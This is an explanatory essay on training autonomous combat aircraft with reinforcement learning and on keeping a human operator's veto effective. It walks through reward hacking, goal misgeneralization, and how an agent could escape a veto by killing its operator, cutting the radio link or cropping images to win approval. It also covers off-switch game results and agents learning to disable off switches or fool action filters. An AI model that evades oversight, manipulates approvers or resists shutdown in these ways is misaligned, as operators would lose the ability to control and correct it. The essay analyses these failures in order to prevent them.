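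The drone received small rewards for keeping its target in the center of the camera's view, so it might have scored well by following the target without ever hitting it. To close this more ordinary loophole, the team also added a bonus for interception that was larger the earlier the drone hit the target.

### Learning the wrong goal

An agent trained in a simulator with perfect physics can still learn the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them for something the designers didn't intend. For example, an agent might avoid every obstacle but go to the wrong place.

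*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarizes an experiment in which an agent earned reward by opening boxes, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every one made sense. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting them, although it no longer needed most of them to open boxes.

The reward in that experiment was correct, which makes goal misgeneralization different from specification gaming. Designers can sometimes find a loophole by rereading the reward, but here they would find nothing wrong, because the training situations never distinguished between two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) argues that even a correct specification isn't enough to ensure that the software learns the right goal.

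A hypothetical CCA is trained to find enemy radars, and in every training mission the enemy radar is the strongest transmitter in the area. An agent that tracks the strongest transmitter earns the same reward as one that tracks the enemy radar, and its rule is simpler to learn. In a war, the strongest transmitter might be on a friendly warship or at a civilian airport. An aircraft that had learned the simpler rule would still fly skillfully and stay hidden from the real threats, but it would show the pilot the wrong target.

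Improving the simulator's physics wouldn't correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that it could do harm, because software that predicts the world better can pursue the wrong goal more competently. Operators would also have less reason to look for a problem than if the aircraft flew badly in a new situation.

Some strange behavior outside training has no goal behind it. Van Hamersveld and colleagues ended each training run as soon as the drone hit or narrowly missed its target, so nothing in training determined what it should do next. In a real flight against a virtual target, they found that the drone maneuvered aggressively after passing the target.

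### Randomizing the simulator

Engineers often compensate for inaccurate physics with domain randomization. They change the simulator's properties at random between training runs, for example by making the aircraft a little heavier or its engine a little weaker. The policy then can't depend on any exact value, and engineers hope the real aircraft's properties will fall within the range used in training.

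A policy trained with too much randomization has to cope with such a wide range of aircraft that it can't fly any one of them especially well, but too little randomization can also hurt performance in real flight. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) trained racing quadcopters with different degrees of randomization and flew them through real gates. Performance improved as randomization fell from 30 percent to 10, but with none, the drone no longer passed through the gates. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026), which used a small quadcopter, recommends varying properties such as mass and thrust by 10 to 20 percent. Its drone flew stably without randomization but held its height less accurately, and too much randomization made control significantly worse.

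These percentages may not apply to fighters. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, warns that conclusions about fast jets drawn from drone simulations would probably be invalid because the aircraft differ in speed and maneuverability. Randomization also covers only the properties someone chose to vary. In the example of the undetected collisions, varying the jets' weight would help very little, because the error was in how often the simulator checked their positions.

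Randomization does not reliably prevent goal misgeneralization either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained this way in simple grid worlds still learned wrong goals. The paper favors training based on regret, the difference between the best possible score in a situation and the agent's actual score.

The radar example shows why this might work. Suppose a friendly radar is the strongest transmitter in 1 of every 100 random missions. An agent that tracks the strongest transmitter still succeeds in the other 99. The intended behavior would succeed in all 100, but the difference in average score is so small that training may never correct the agent. In the mission it fails, however, the agent scores zero when it could have had a full score. Training that selects the missions with the most regret would keep returning to that mission until the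 agent got it right.

Regret-based methods were more robust in the experiments, but they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for. They also need somebody to think of putting friendly radars in the simulator.

### The ACE flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program (ACE), which included the AlphaDogfight Trials, moved from simulated F-16s to a real one in December 2022. The aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 whose flight controls can imitate those of other aircraft. Four organizations flew their agents on it against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the program manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations.

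The early simulations had no rules about "how not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Without such rules, an agent faces no penalty for turning hard enough to damage a real aircraft. The team added structural limits before the flights, and nobody has reported that the agents had learned to exploit their absence. But the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, and it is hard to know how much the missing limits had helped them.

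Shield AI also says that simulation and flight did not match exactly. In early flights, pilots found that its agent closed in too aggressively for gun shots. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to the distance from the opponent, and engineers added it to the training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately. It doesn't say whether the original behavior came from the simulated physics or from the reward. The reward is at least a plausible cause, because Heron's agent had also charged its opponents in the AlphaDogfight Trials, where the scoring encouraged it.

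The team made such corrections often, changing over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Accounts differ on whether the 21 flights include the dogfights that followed. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes nearly daily reprogramming of the agents. Each flight was therefore evidence about that day's version, and the next version might fly differently.

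In September 2023, the X-62A fought a human-piloted F-16 in what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first in-air tests of AI against such an aircraft. The testers began with defensive maneuvers, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That distance is four times the 500-foot minimum in the training rules. Shield AI used a minimum separation of 1,000 feet and a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet for its own agent.

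An official in DARPA's video, which The War Zone quotes, said there were no violations of the training rules. The official also said the X-62A's safety features, including automatic trips, let the team take greater technical risks. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. Unlike the AlphaDogfight agents, the X-62A's agents had practiced under the rules. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* reports that the team trained and tested the agents for compliance with combat training rules, collision avoidance and clear lines of fire.

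The win-loss record of the dogfights remains secret. Officials refused to release it, citing "national security", according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. DefenseScoop quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, as saying in December 2023 that in DARPA's work the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but it isn't clear from his remarks whether he meant the flights or the simulations. Without the record, outsiders can't tell how much fighting ability the agents gave up to obey the rules, or whether their advantage in simulation carried over to real flight.

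The flights also left out much of what makes real combat difficult. According to *Search*, the X-62A's agent received the opponent's data directly and did not have to find the opponent with sensors. Real sensors can give false warnings or lose a target, and an agent trained on perfect data may handle these errors badly. More recent tests have begun to address this problem. In flights around April 2026, an X-62A agent used an infrared sensor to track a real T-38 jet and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The announcement doesn't give the number of failed attempts.

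AI has since flown standard fleet F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit. DARPA (2026) plans to use them for multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. Its program manager said many hard questions remained about how well AI agents perform and how far people can trust them.

### Have Remy

Students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin throughout 2025 on Have Remy, a project on agents that dodge missiles. It is a clearer public example of domain randomization on a fighter than ACE.

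Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified, randomized simulations. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the team hoped that real flight would fall within that variation. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators. In the last of these, students sat in a cockpit and watched the maneuvers they expected to experience in the air. At least five agents reached the X-62A, which made about six flights in the fall of 2025.

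Starting with a crude simulator allows a very large number of runs because it is fast. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) mentions billions of simulated missions and training that took hours. An agent that depends on the crude simulator's errors may also fail in the next simulator, which would reveal the problem. But if all the simulators share an error, an agent that exploits it can pass every stage.

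In the flight tests, the crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The agent tried to evade a simulated missile until it escaped, was hit or exceeded a safety limit, and then the crew took back control. The agent usually did what pilots expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving.

On one run, the aircraft needed to turn left. A pilot would normally bank left and pull back on the stick, which presses the crew into their seats. The agent instead banked right and pushed the stick forward. The jet swung left in a wide outside turn and then dived, while Wang, in the front seat, floated upward. He called the flight "extremely nauseating". People tolerate this upward force, called negative g, much less well than the normal kind, and a human pilot would have been very unlikely to choose the maneuver.

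The participants said the agents had moved successfully from simulation to flight. The participants were testing the training method and did not expect the agents to dodge every missile, since escape was impossible in some scenarios. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the negative-g maneuver worked.

### Judging unfamiliar maneuvers

A maneuver like this may be sound even though no instructor would teach it. Pilots avoid negative g partly to protect themselves, which isn't a concern in an uncrewed aircraft. A missile designed for targets that turn the way human pilots do might also have more trouble with one that doesn't. But the agent may have pushed into negative g simply because its reward didn't penalize crew discomfort, or because the simulator modeled negative g slightly wrong.

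A solution's strangeness is poor evidence of whether it is legitimate. Feldt's brakes were suspiciously good, and they turned out to depend on an error. Lehman and colleagues also describe a program for routing signals that seemed to have too few rules to do its job. The researchers suspected another exploit, but when they tested the program on every possible input, it was right every time. It made legitimate use of the order in which the computer evaluated the rules.

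Engineers can't test an aircraft on every possible input, but they can investigate why a maneuver succeeds. They could replay the negative-g turn in a different simulator, or change one assumption at a time and see when it stops working. If the maneuver fails after a small correction to the lift at negative angles, the agent was probably exploiting the old value. They could also penalize negative g and train again. If the new agent escapes just as often with an ordinary turn, the original maneuver had no advantage.

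Flying the maneuver gives better evidence, but only about the parts of the test that are real. Lockheed Martin used monitoring software to check whether its agents flew in the air as they had in simulation, and engineers could later recreate the real behavior in the simulator. A close match suggests that the F-16 model was good enough for that maneuver, but provides no evidence about the missile, which was simulated both times. If the simulated missile was worse than a real one at following a target through a negative-g turn, the agent would have escaped both in the simulator and over Edwards Air Force Base, but a real missile would have shot it down in combat.

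A maneuver that beats real missiles can still be wrong for the mission. A sudden outside turn might take a CCA across the path of the crewed fighter beside it, whose pilot expected it to turn the other way. Shield AI's engineers asked test pilots whether the agent's tactics worked and whether they could anticipate what it would do. Predictability matters less for an aircraft flying alone, and may be a disadvantage if the enemy can also anticipate its moves.

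A reasonable standard would be to accept an unfamiliar maneuver if engineers can identify why it works, it stays within the aircraft's limits, and it is acceptable to anyone flying nearby. By that standard, the published evidence doesn't show whether Have Remy's turn was a fault or a discovery.

### Do more capable systems game their objectives more?

A more capable system might understand its task better and so need loopholes less, but it might also be better at finding them. Researchers have found evidence for both, depending largely on the kind of system they studied.

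Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the experiments closest to flight control in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built four reinforcement-learning tasks with flawed rewards, then varied factors such as network size, action precision and training length. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on what the designers wanted. In some cases the behavior changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold, so testing a slightly weaker agent would have given little warning.

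Recent work on language models mostly finds the opposite. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features in realistic ways. All the models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, but none eliminated it. One agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs instead of the compiler it was supposed to write.

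The gap also grew with the size of the task, reaching 100 percentage points in the worst cases on the largest tasks. Giving the agents more attempts to improve their code didn't reliably help. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. This seems too broad, since a weak model may fail the hidden tests because it can't get the parts of a large program to work together. Some of the apparent improvement in stronger models may just be better programming.

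*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found less hacking in larger models. Its largest model still had a hacking rate of 11.9 percent after training with an improved reward on clean data. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the reverse in one coding environment, where visible hacking appeared only in models above a certain size. These models had also developed a measurable ability to predict what the automatic grader would accept.

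The evidence has weaknesses. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several such experiments and gives cautionary ratings to one on reasoning models, partly because its results may not hold outside the test setting. In another experiment, language models that had trained on tasks they could game went on to rewrite their own reward, but this happened in under 1 percent of trials and after an artificial training sequence.

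Few of the encouraging results from language models are likely to carry over to a small flight-control network. A larger language model can work out from written instructions what a programmer probably wanted. Van Hamersveld's interceptor uses a single network that turns 114 numbers, such as the target's estimated position, into four commands for the throttle and control surfaces, and it has no instructions to interpret. Making the network larger or training it for longer would make it better at collecting reward, including any reward the designers attached to the wrong thing. It also can't model how a grader works, so the more elaborate kinds of cheating don't carry over either.

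Pan and colleagues' results are therefore a better guide for these networks, even though they are older and cover only four tasks. An agent that behaved well after a week of training could find an exploit in the second week. If a CCA's mission autonomy used a large language model to plan, the newer studies would be more relevant, especially the finding that gaps grow with task length.

SpecBench's method is easier to apply to combat aircraft than its results. Engineers can keep some missions out of training, such as ones in which a friendly ship has the strongest radar, and compare the agent's scores on them with its scores on familiar missions. A large gap would show them which missions to investigate, but not whether the cause was a simulator error, a wrong goal or a lack of skill.

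## Keeping the operator's veto effective

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that attacked its own operator. In his account, the Air Force was training the drone in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator had a veto, the power to refuse or stop an attack. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said, according to the conference report quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* (2023). When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that relayed the operator's orders.

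The event never happened. Hamilton later told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that it had run any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) found no evidence for the original account, though it could not check every simulation the Air Force or its partners might have run and had no details of where the thought experiment came from. Hamilton still maintained that the Air Force wouldn't need to run such a simulation "to realize that this is a plausible outcome".

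### What the story requires

Whether the outcome is plausible depends on several design choices that Hamilton's account mostly leaves out.

The first condition for a drone to turn against its operator is a reward that gives it points for destroying a site whether or not the operator approved the attack. If unapproved attacks earn no points, the drone has no reason to remove the operator.

In the conference report, the human gives the final "go" or "no-go". The story also works only if the drone must obey a "no-go" it receives but may fire when it receives no answer. If the drone needed a "go" to fire, killing the operator or destroying the tower would end its scoring. If it could fire despite a "no-go", it would have no reason to attack either one.

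For a simulated aircraft to attack the operator and the tower, somebody must have placed both on the map as objects that a missile can destroy, and allowed the mission to continue afterwards. A simpler simulator would represent the operator only as a stream of yes and no answers, so the aircraft would have no operator to target.

Finally, the drone has to learn that attacking the operator earns it more points. A reinforcement learning system would have to hit the operator by chance during training, score higher than usual, and do so often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. Planning software could find the strategy without such accidents, but it would need a model in which the vetoes come from a particular place and stop when that place is destroyed.

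The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could make such attacks impossible, for example by marking off areas where the weapons won't work. Designers don't have to make the choices in the story, so "plausible" seems too strong for the version in which the operator dies. In a milder version, the aircraft drops behind a ridge, out of radio range, which doesn't require a weapon or any information about where the operator is. If silence counts as permission, training flights that happened to lose radio contact would score higher than the others, and the policy could drift toward flying where reception is bad.

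### Arithmetic of a veto

Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three of them. An aircraft that obeys earns 70 points. Without the veto, it would earn 100, so any way of escaping the veto is worth up to 30 points.

The table compares four ways of scoring this mission, assuming that the aircraft obeys every veto it receives and treats silence as permission. The last column covers the case where the aircraft gets the operator to change one "no" to a "yes".

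| Scoring rule | Obey | Kill the operator | Cut the link | Change one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for each site destroyed | 70 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| 10 points only for approved sites destroyed | 70 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 10 points for each site destroyed or vetoed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The 50-point penalty means the aircraft would lose more points than it gained by killing the operator, but it doesn't protect the communication link. If designers added a penalty for hitting the tower, the aircraft could still jam its own receiver or fire before the operator had time to answer. Each penalty covers only one way of avoiding a veto and, like the penalty for crossing closed airspace, stops working if the mission is worth enough points. A penalty for disobeying a veto also wouldn't apply if the veto never reached the aircraft.

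Rewarding only approved attacks removes the gain from cutting the link and gives the aircraft an incentive to keep the radio working. But it also makes each approval worth 10 points. Suppose one of the vetoed sites is next to a school, and the operator approves the attack 5 percent of the time when the display shows the school and 50 percent of the time when the picture is cropped to leave it out. Cropping raises the expected score for that site from 0.5 points to 5. Software that learns how to present targets could learn to crop this way without any concept of deceit, because tighter pictures were followed by approval more often. It could also learn to ask again after a refusal, or to ask when the operator is busy.

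The last rule gives the aircraft the same reward for a veto as for destroying the site. The aircraft then gains nothing by interfering with the veto, but it also gains nothing by keeping the link working. The rule also gives it a reason to seek vetoes. If destroying a site is worth 10 points and each attack has a 10 percent risk of failure, an attack yields 9 points on average while a veto yields a certain 10, so the aircraft does better by proposing targets that no operator would accept.

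A better rule for training is to score each attack against what a fully informed operator would have decided. The simulation includes the school's location, so it can deduct points for attacking the site even if the veto never arrived or the operator was misled into allowing the attack. This depends on the designers being able to say what the right decision was, which is easier for a school than for a commander's change of plan.

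If engineers freeze the policy after training, it collects no reward in flight and won't discover a new trick halfway through a mission, but it can still repeat one it learned in the simulator. Planning software searches for high-scoring plans during the mission, so it could find a trick that nobody saw in testing.

### Making it worthwhile to wait

Researchers have looked for ways to build software that does better, by its own objective, when it leaves the veto in place. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can take an action at once, bypassing the human, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. If the action goes ahead, both receive a payoff of U, the action's value to the human. Otherwise, both receive zero. The human knows U, but the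 robot has only an estimate.

The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is an average over the robot's beliefs and p(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead.

Suppose the software on a CCA is 80 percent sure that a truck carries a hostile radar, which would make an attack worth 10 to the pilot. There is a 20 percent chance that the truck is something the pilot would not want to hit, which would make the attack worth −30. Attacking at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average, and giving up is worth 0. If the pilot always judges correctly, waiting for the pilot's decision is worth 8, or 6 more than attacking at once, because the pilot allows the good attack and stops the bad one.

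Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse if the human is rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot is also uncertain whether the action is good or bad. A rational human blocks only harmful actions, so a robot with the same goals as the human loses nothing by waiting. The drone in Hamilton's story instead treats its points as the definition of what is good, so a veto gives it no information and only lowers its score.

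The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the pilot gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the target, waiting is worth 8 − 14e in the example, which is better than attacking at once until the pilot is wrong about 43 percent of the time. But if the software is 99 percent sure of the target, attacking at once is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.2e, so attacking at once is better even if the pilot is wrong only 3 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise found that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain and knows the human to be irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that when the human has limited rationality, the robot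 will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

This is a problem for weapons because engineers try to make target recognition more confident, and in this model greater confidence makes the veto dispensable. Software that is 99 percent confident has the same incentive to bypass the pilot whether or not that confidence is justified.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programming errors can remove the software's incentive to obey a veto too. If the designers leave out something the human might care about, the software can't be uncertain about it and won't treat a veto on those grounds as useful information. Carey argued for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module is correct.

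The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption and found that even a robot serving a perfectly rational human may do better by not asking. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of the operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

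| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code it is proposing to run. The human's best policy is then to refuse on the old system, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and accept on the new one, where the average is +2. This gives an overall average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

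A pilot and a CCA often have this kind of split knowledge. The aircraft has the radar signal, and the pilot knows what the commander said ten minutes ago. Garber and colleagues found that the problem disappears if the robot can send the human everything it observes, but a data link in combat may be too narrow or too exposed for that. Giving the human only somewhat more information can make the robot defer less, so it is not a reliable fix. Their model also assumes no penalty for asking the human, but a pilot takes time to answer, and the truck may drive away in the meantime.

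*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a system that learns human preferences will shut down properly. The human must not ask for shutdown unnecessarily, and the system must know what the human can observe. It is not safe to assume that either condition holds when the human is a pilot in a dogfight.

In these models, the robot bypasses the human only when doing so gives the human a better result on average. A commander may still object to this, preferring that a person decide on each attack even if some targets are missed. The simpler solution is Carey's small module, such as a release circuit that will not fire the missile without a valid approval, whatever the planning software has calculated.

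Another result favors keeping the veto out of the reward. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and usually add requirements such as not deceiving them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proved that no single reward number can satisfy all five of the standard criteria across a broad class of environments with an action that permanently replaces the system's reward with a higher one. A flight computer need not offer such an action, so the proof doesn't mean that every reward for a combat aircraft must fail.

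*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) is skeptical of the wider argument that capable systems will resist shutdown. Staying switched on may help with one goal without serving a system's goals as a whole, so the argument needs further assumptions about what those goals are and how much each one counts. Thorstad also argues that the technical remedies greatly reduce performance. His subject is catastrophe from much more powerful systems, but the first point fits the drone, which had an incentive to resist only because it scored points for missile sites and nothing else. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven current AI models complied with shutdown requests in every scenario, although refusals were rare overall.

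### Interruptions during training

A veto can also distort what software learns, even if the reward has no mistake in it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for the more important job of fetching a box from outside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

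An aircraft could pick up the same kind of bias. If operators veto most attacks near towns, a policy that learns from those missions may stop searching near towns, even though the operators objected only to the attacks and wanted the searching to continue.

Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how its learning algorithm estimates the value of an action. Many algorithms add the immediate reward to the value of what comes next. Q-learning, a standard method, uses the best action available next. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action the system takes next, even if a person forced it. Suppose an operator takes over the warehouse robot and drives it inside on half its trips. Ignoring any discount for delay, Q-learning would still value a trip at 1, since the best next action is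 to carry the box. Sarsa would value it at 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When a person interrupts, the update uses the action the policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

The proofs require that the reward already be correct and that some interruptions fail to take effect early on, so that the system can find out what happens without them. Letting interruptions fail is acceptable in a simulator but not with live missiles. Orseau and Armstrong also said it was unclear whether the result could extend to policy search, a family of methods that adjust the policy directly.

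*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that methods that treat the policy as a black box and keep whatever collects the most reward, such as evolutionary algorithms, take interruptions into account. They can favor policies that steer toward situations where the supervisor has less power, by hiding or by disabling the off switch, or that avoid setting off the supervisor's alarm. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the software filter checking its actions. Public accounts of CCA software reveal too little about its training to show which of these results applies.

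Ignoring interruptions has drawbacks. Langlois and Everitt point out that a system that disregards changes to its actions will also fail to avoid damaging itself. It also learns nothing from the veto, which in the off-switch game is valuable evidence about what the human wants. If a pilot vetoes an attack on a truck because an ambulance is behind it, an air force would want the aircraft to treat the next ambulance differently, but not to learn to avoid pilots who veto attacks. One workable arrangement is for engineers to study the vetoes after each flight and revise the objective accordingly, while never training the policy on having been overruled.

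### Approval or supervision

An operator's veto can work by approval, where the weapon doesn't fire until a person says yes, or by supervision, where it fires unless a person says no. Supervision is quicker but has a worse record. The Air Force says that a human will decide on every weapon release from a CCA, which is approval.

*Patriot Wars*, by the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017), describes two modes of the US Army's Patriot air defense system. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches unless the operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be a real target. Patriot, however, covers lower airspace that is full of friendly aircraft. The Army's guidance when it first fielded Patriot was not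 to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for step-by-step human control, and after the 1991 Gulf War the Army came to rely on automatic mode.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 in two of the system's 11 engagements. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to get a second look at each target. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until somebody made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18.

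The standby arrangement meant that operators had to approve an attack rather than just supervise, but approving looked exactly like getting ready. On a CCA, authorizing an attack should be a separate action with no other meaning, and the display should show the pilot which mode the aircraft is in.

Hawley blames naive trust in the system and poor preparation of its crews. Such a crew, he says in a quote published by Breaking Defense, makes an automated system "a de facto fully automated system". An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thought unwarranted because the crews had done what their training taught them. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on the software, and on a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote it. The two explanations are compatible, since better software might have rejected the false track and a better-prepared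 crew might have known what the order would do. Organization also matters. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS system and concludes that organizations can use the same technology in very different ways.

### Time to decide

Approval and supervision fail differently when the operator runs out of time. Suppose one pilot supervises four aircraft, and each proposes a target every two minutes, for a total of two proposals a minute. If the pilot needs 40 seconds to judge each one, a quarter of the proposals get no review. Aircraft that need approval don't attack those targets, while aircraft that are only supervised attack them without anyone having looked.

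A pilot who is also flying a fighter will have less than 40 seconds for some of these decisions. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American advocacy group, argues that under realistic conditions supervision turns into rubber-stamping, because machines work faster than people can think. The argument is weaker when the aircraft needs the pilot's approval to fire, because the missile isn't launched while the pilot decides. But a pilot with a queue of requests can also approve them without looking, and the aircraft's software influences how long the queue gets and how much warning the pilot has for each request.

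Long quiet periods also make it hard to stay alert. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of Army air defense training asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A CCA operator on a long patrol would have the same difficulty.

### Trusting the software too much

Even an operator with plenty of time may accept bad advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In the first of their two experiments, 135 people each completed 12 trials. In each trial, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each image as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians.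 After a humanoid robot agreed or disagreed, the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot's answers were random. The participants did not know this, although the robot had told them it could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their decision about whether to kill in 62 percent of cases. Their accuracy in identifying targets was 72 percent at first and fell to 54 percent after the robot disagreed, little better than guessing. People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to give in to it.

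These averages imply that participants who were right at first switched to the wrong answer slightly more than half the time. If the same rate held for operators, one who would have caught seven of ten false targets alone would catch only three or four after receiving the software's assessment.

The result may well not hold for military operators. Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to be uncertain and did not intend it as a model of real military procedure. The participants never found out whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn that the robot's advice was worthless. A trained pilot with a clear image and months of experience with the software should do better. The experiment is more troubling for the popular remedy of having operators commit to a judgment before they see the machine's, because Holbrook's participants did this and most still changed their minds.

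People reversed their decisions less often when they had first identified the target as civilian, which suggests some reluctance to kill on a machine's advice. An air force could build on that reluctance by making refusal easier. The attack would lapse if the operator did nothing, and the screen would show the strongest evidence against attacking as well as the evidence for it.

### A flight without a veto

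In December 2020, at Beale Air Force Base in California, the U.S. Air Force deliberately flew a U-2 spy plane whose pilot couldn't overrule ARTUµ, the software controlling its radar and other sensors. According to the Air Force's *AI Copilot*, this was the first time AI had flown as a working crew member on a military aircraft.

A human pilot flew the U-2 during a simulated missile strike. The AI, ARTUµ, looked for enemy launchers while the pilot looked for threatening aircraft, but they shared one radar. Will Roper, who ran Air Force acquisition, wrote that ARTUµ had the final say on whether the radar searched for missiles or protected the aircraft, "with no pilot override", according to The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane's Sensors*.

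Kahn (2020), in *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots*, reports that the Air Force adapted MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, and trained it on a game that gave points for finding targets and deducted them if the U-2 was shot down. (DeepMind said it had no role in the project.) The pilot's protection therefore depended on how many points the designers deducted for losing the aircraft. If, to use invented values, a launcher earned 1 point and a shootdown lost 20, the software would keep searching for one more launcher until the added risk of being shot down reached 5 percent. A pilot might have set a much lower limit, but the pilot on this flight had no way to impose one.

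An Air Force spokesman said the designers left out the override "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment". Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor and spokesperson for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, called that explanation disingenuous and said directing sensors was only a small step from directing weapons. He noted that the reconnaissance helped select targets for the simulated strike. Roper himself said the Air Force wasn't ready for fully autonomous aircraft because enemies could fool current AI too easily.

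The test posed little danger because the U-2 carried no weapons and the enemy was another computer program. On an armed CCA, the same arrangement would give the software more influence over what the pilot sees before approving an attack.

### When the link fails

An operator can veto an aircraft's actions only while the two can communicate. When the connection fails, which engineers call lost link, the aircraft has to follow instructions that people gave it earlier. It can return to base, loiter until the link comes back, or continue the mission.

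Returning home is the most cautious choice for people on the ground, but it abandons the mission. The enemy can also exploit it easily, because jamming the link for long enough sends every aircraft home. If the route home is always the same, the enemy can wait along it. A crewed fighter that was counting on the CCA for protection is also suddenly left without it.

Loitering makes sense if the interruption is likely to be short, since the operator can then resume where they left off. But it burns fuel, and circling near a missile battery is dangerous. Loitering also needs a time limit that leaves enough fuel for the flight home.

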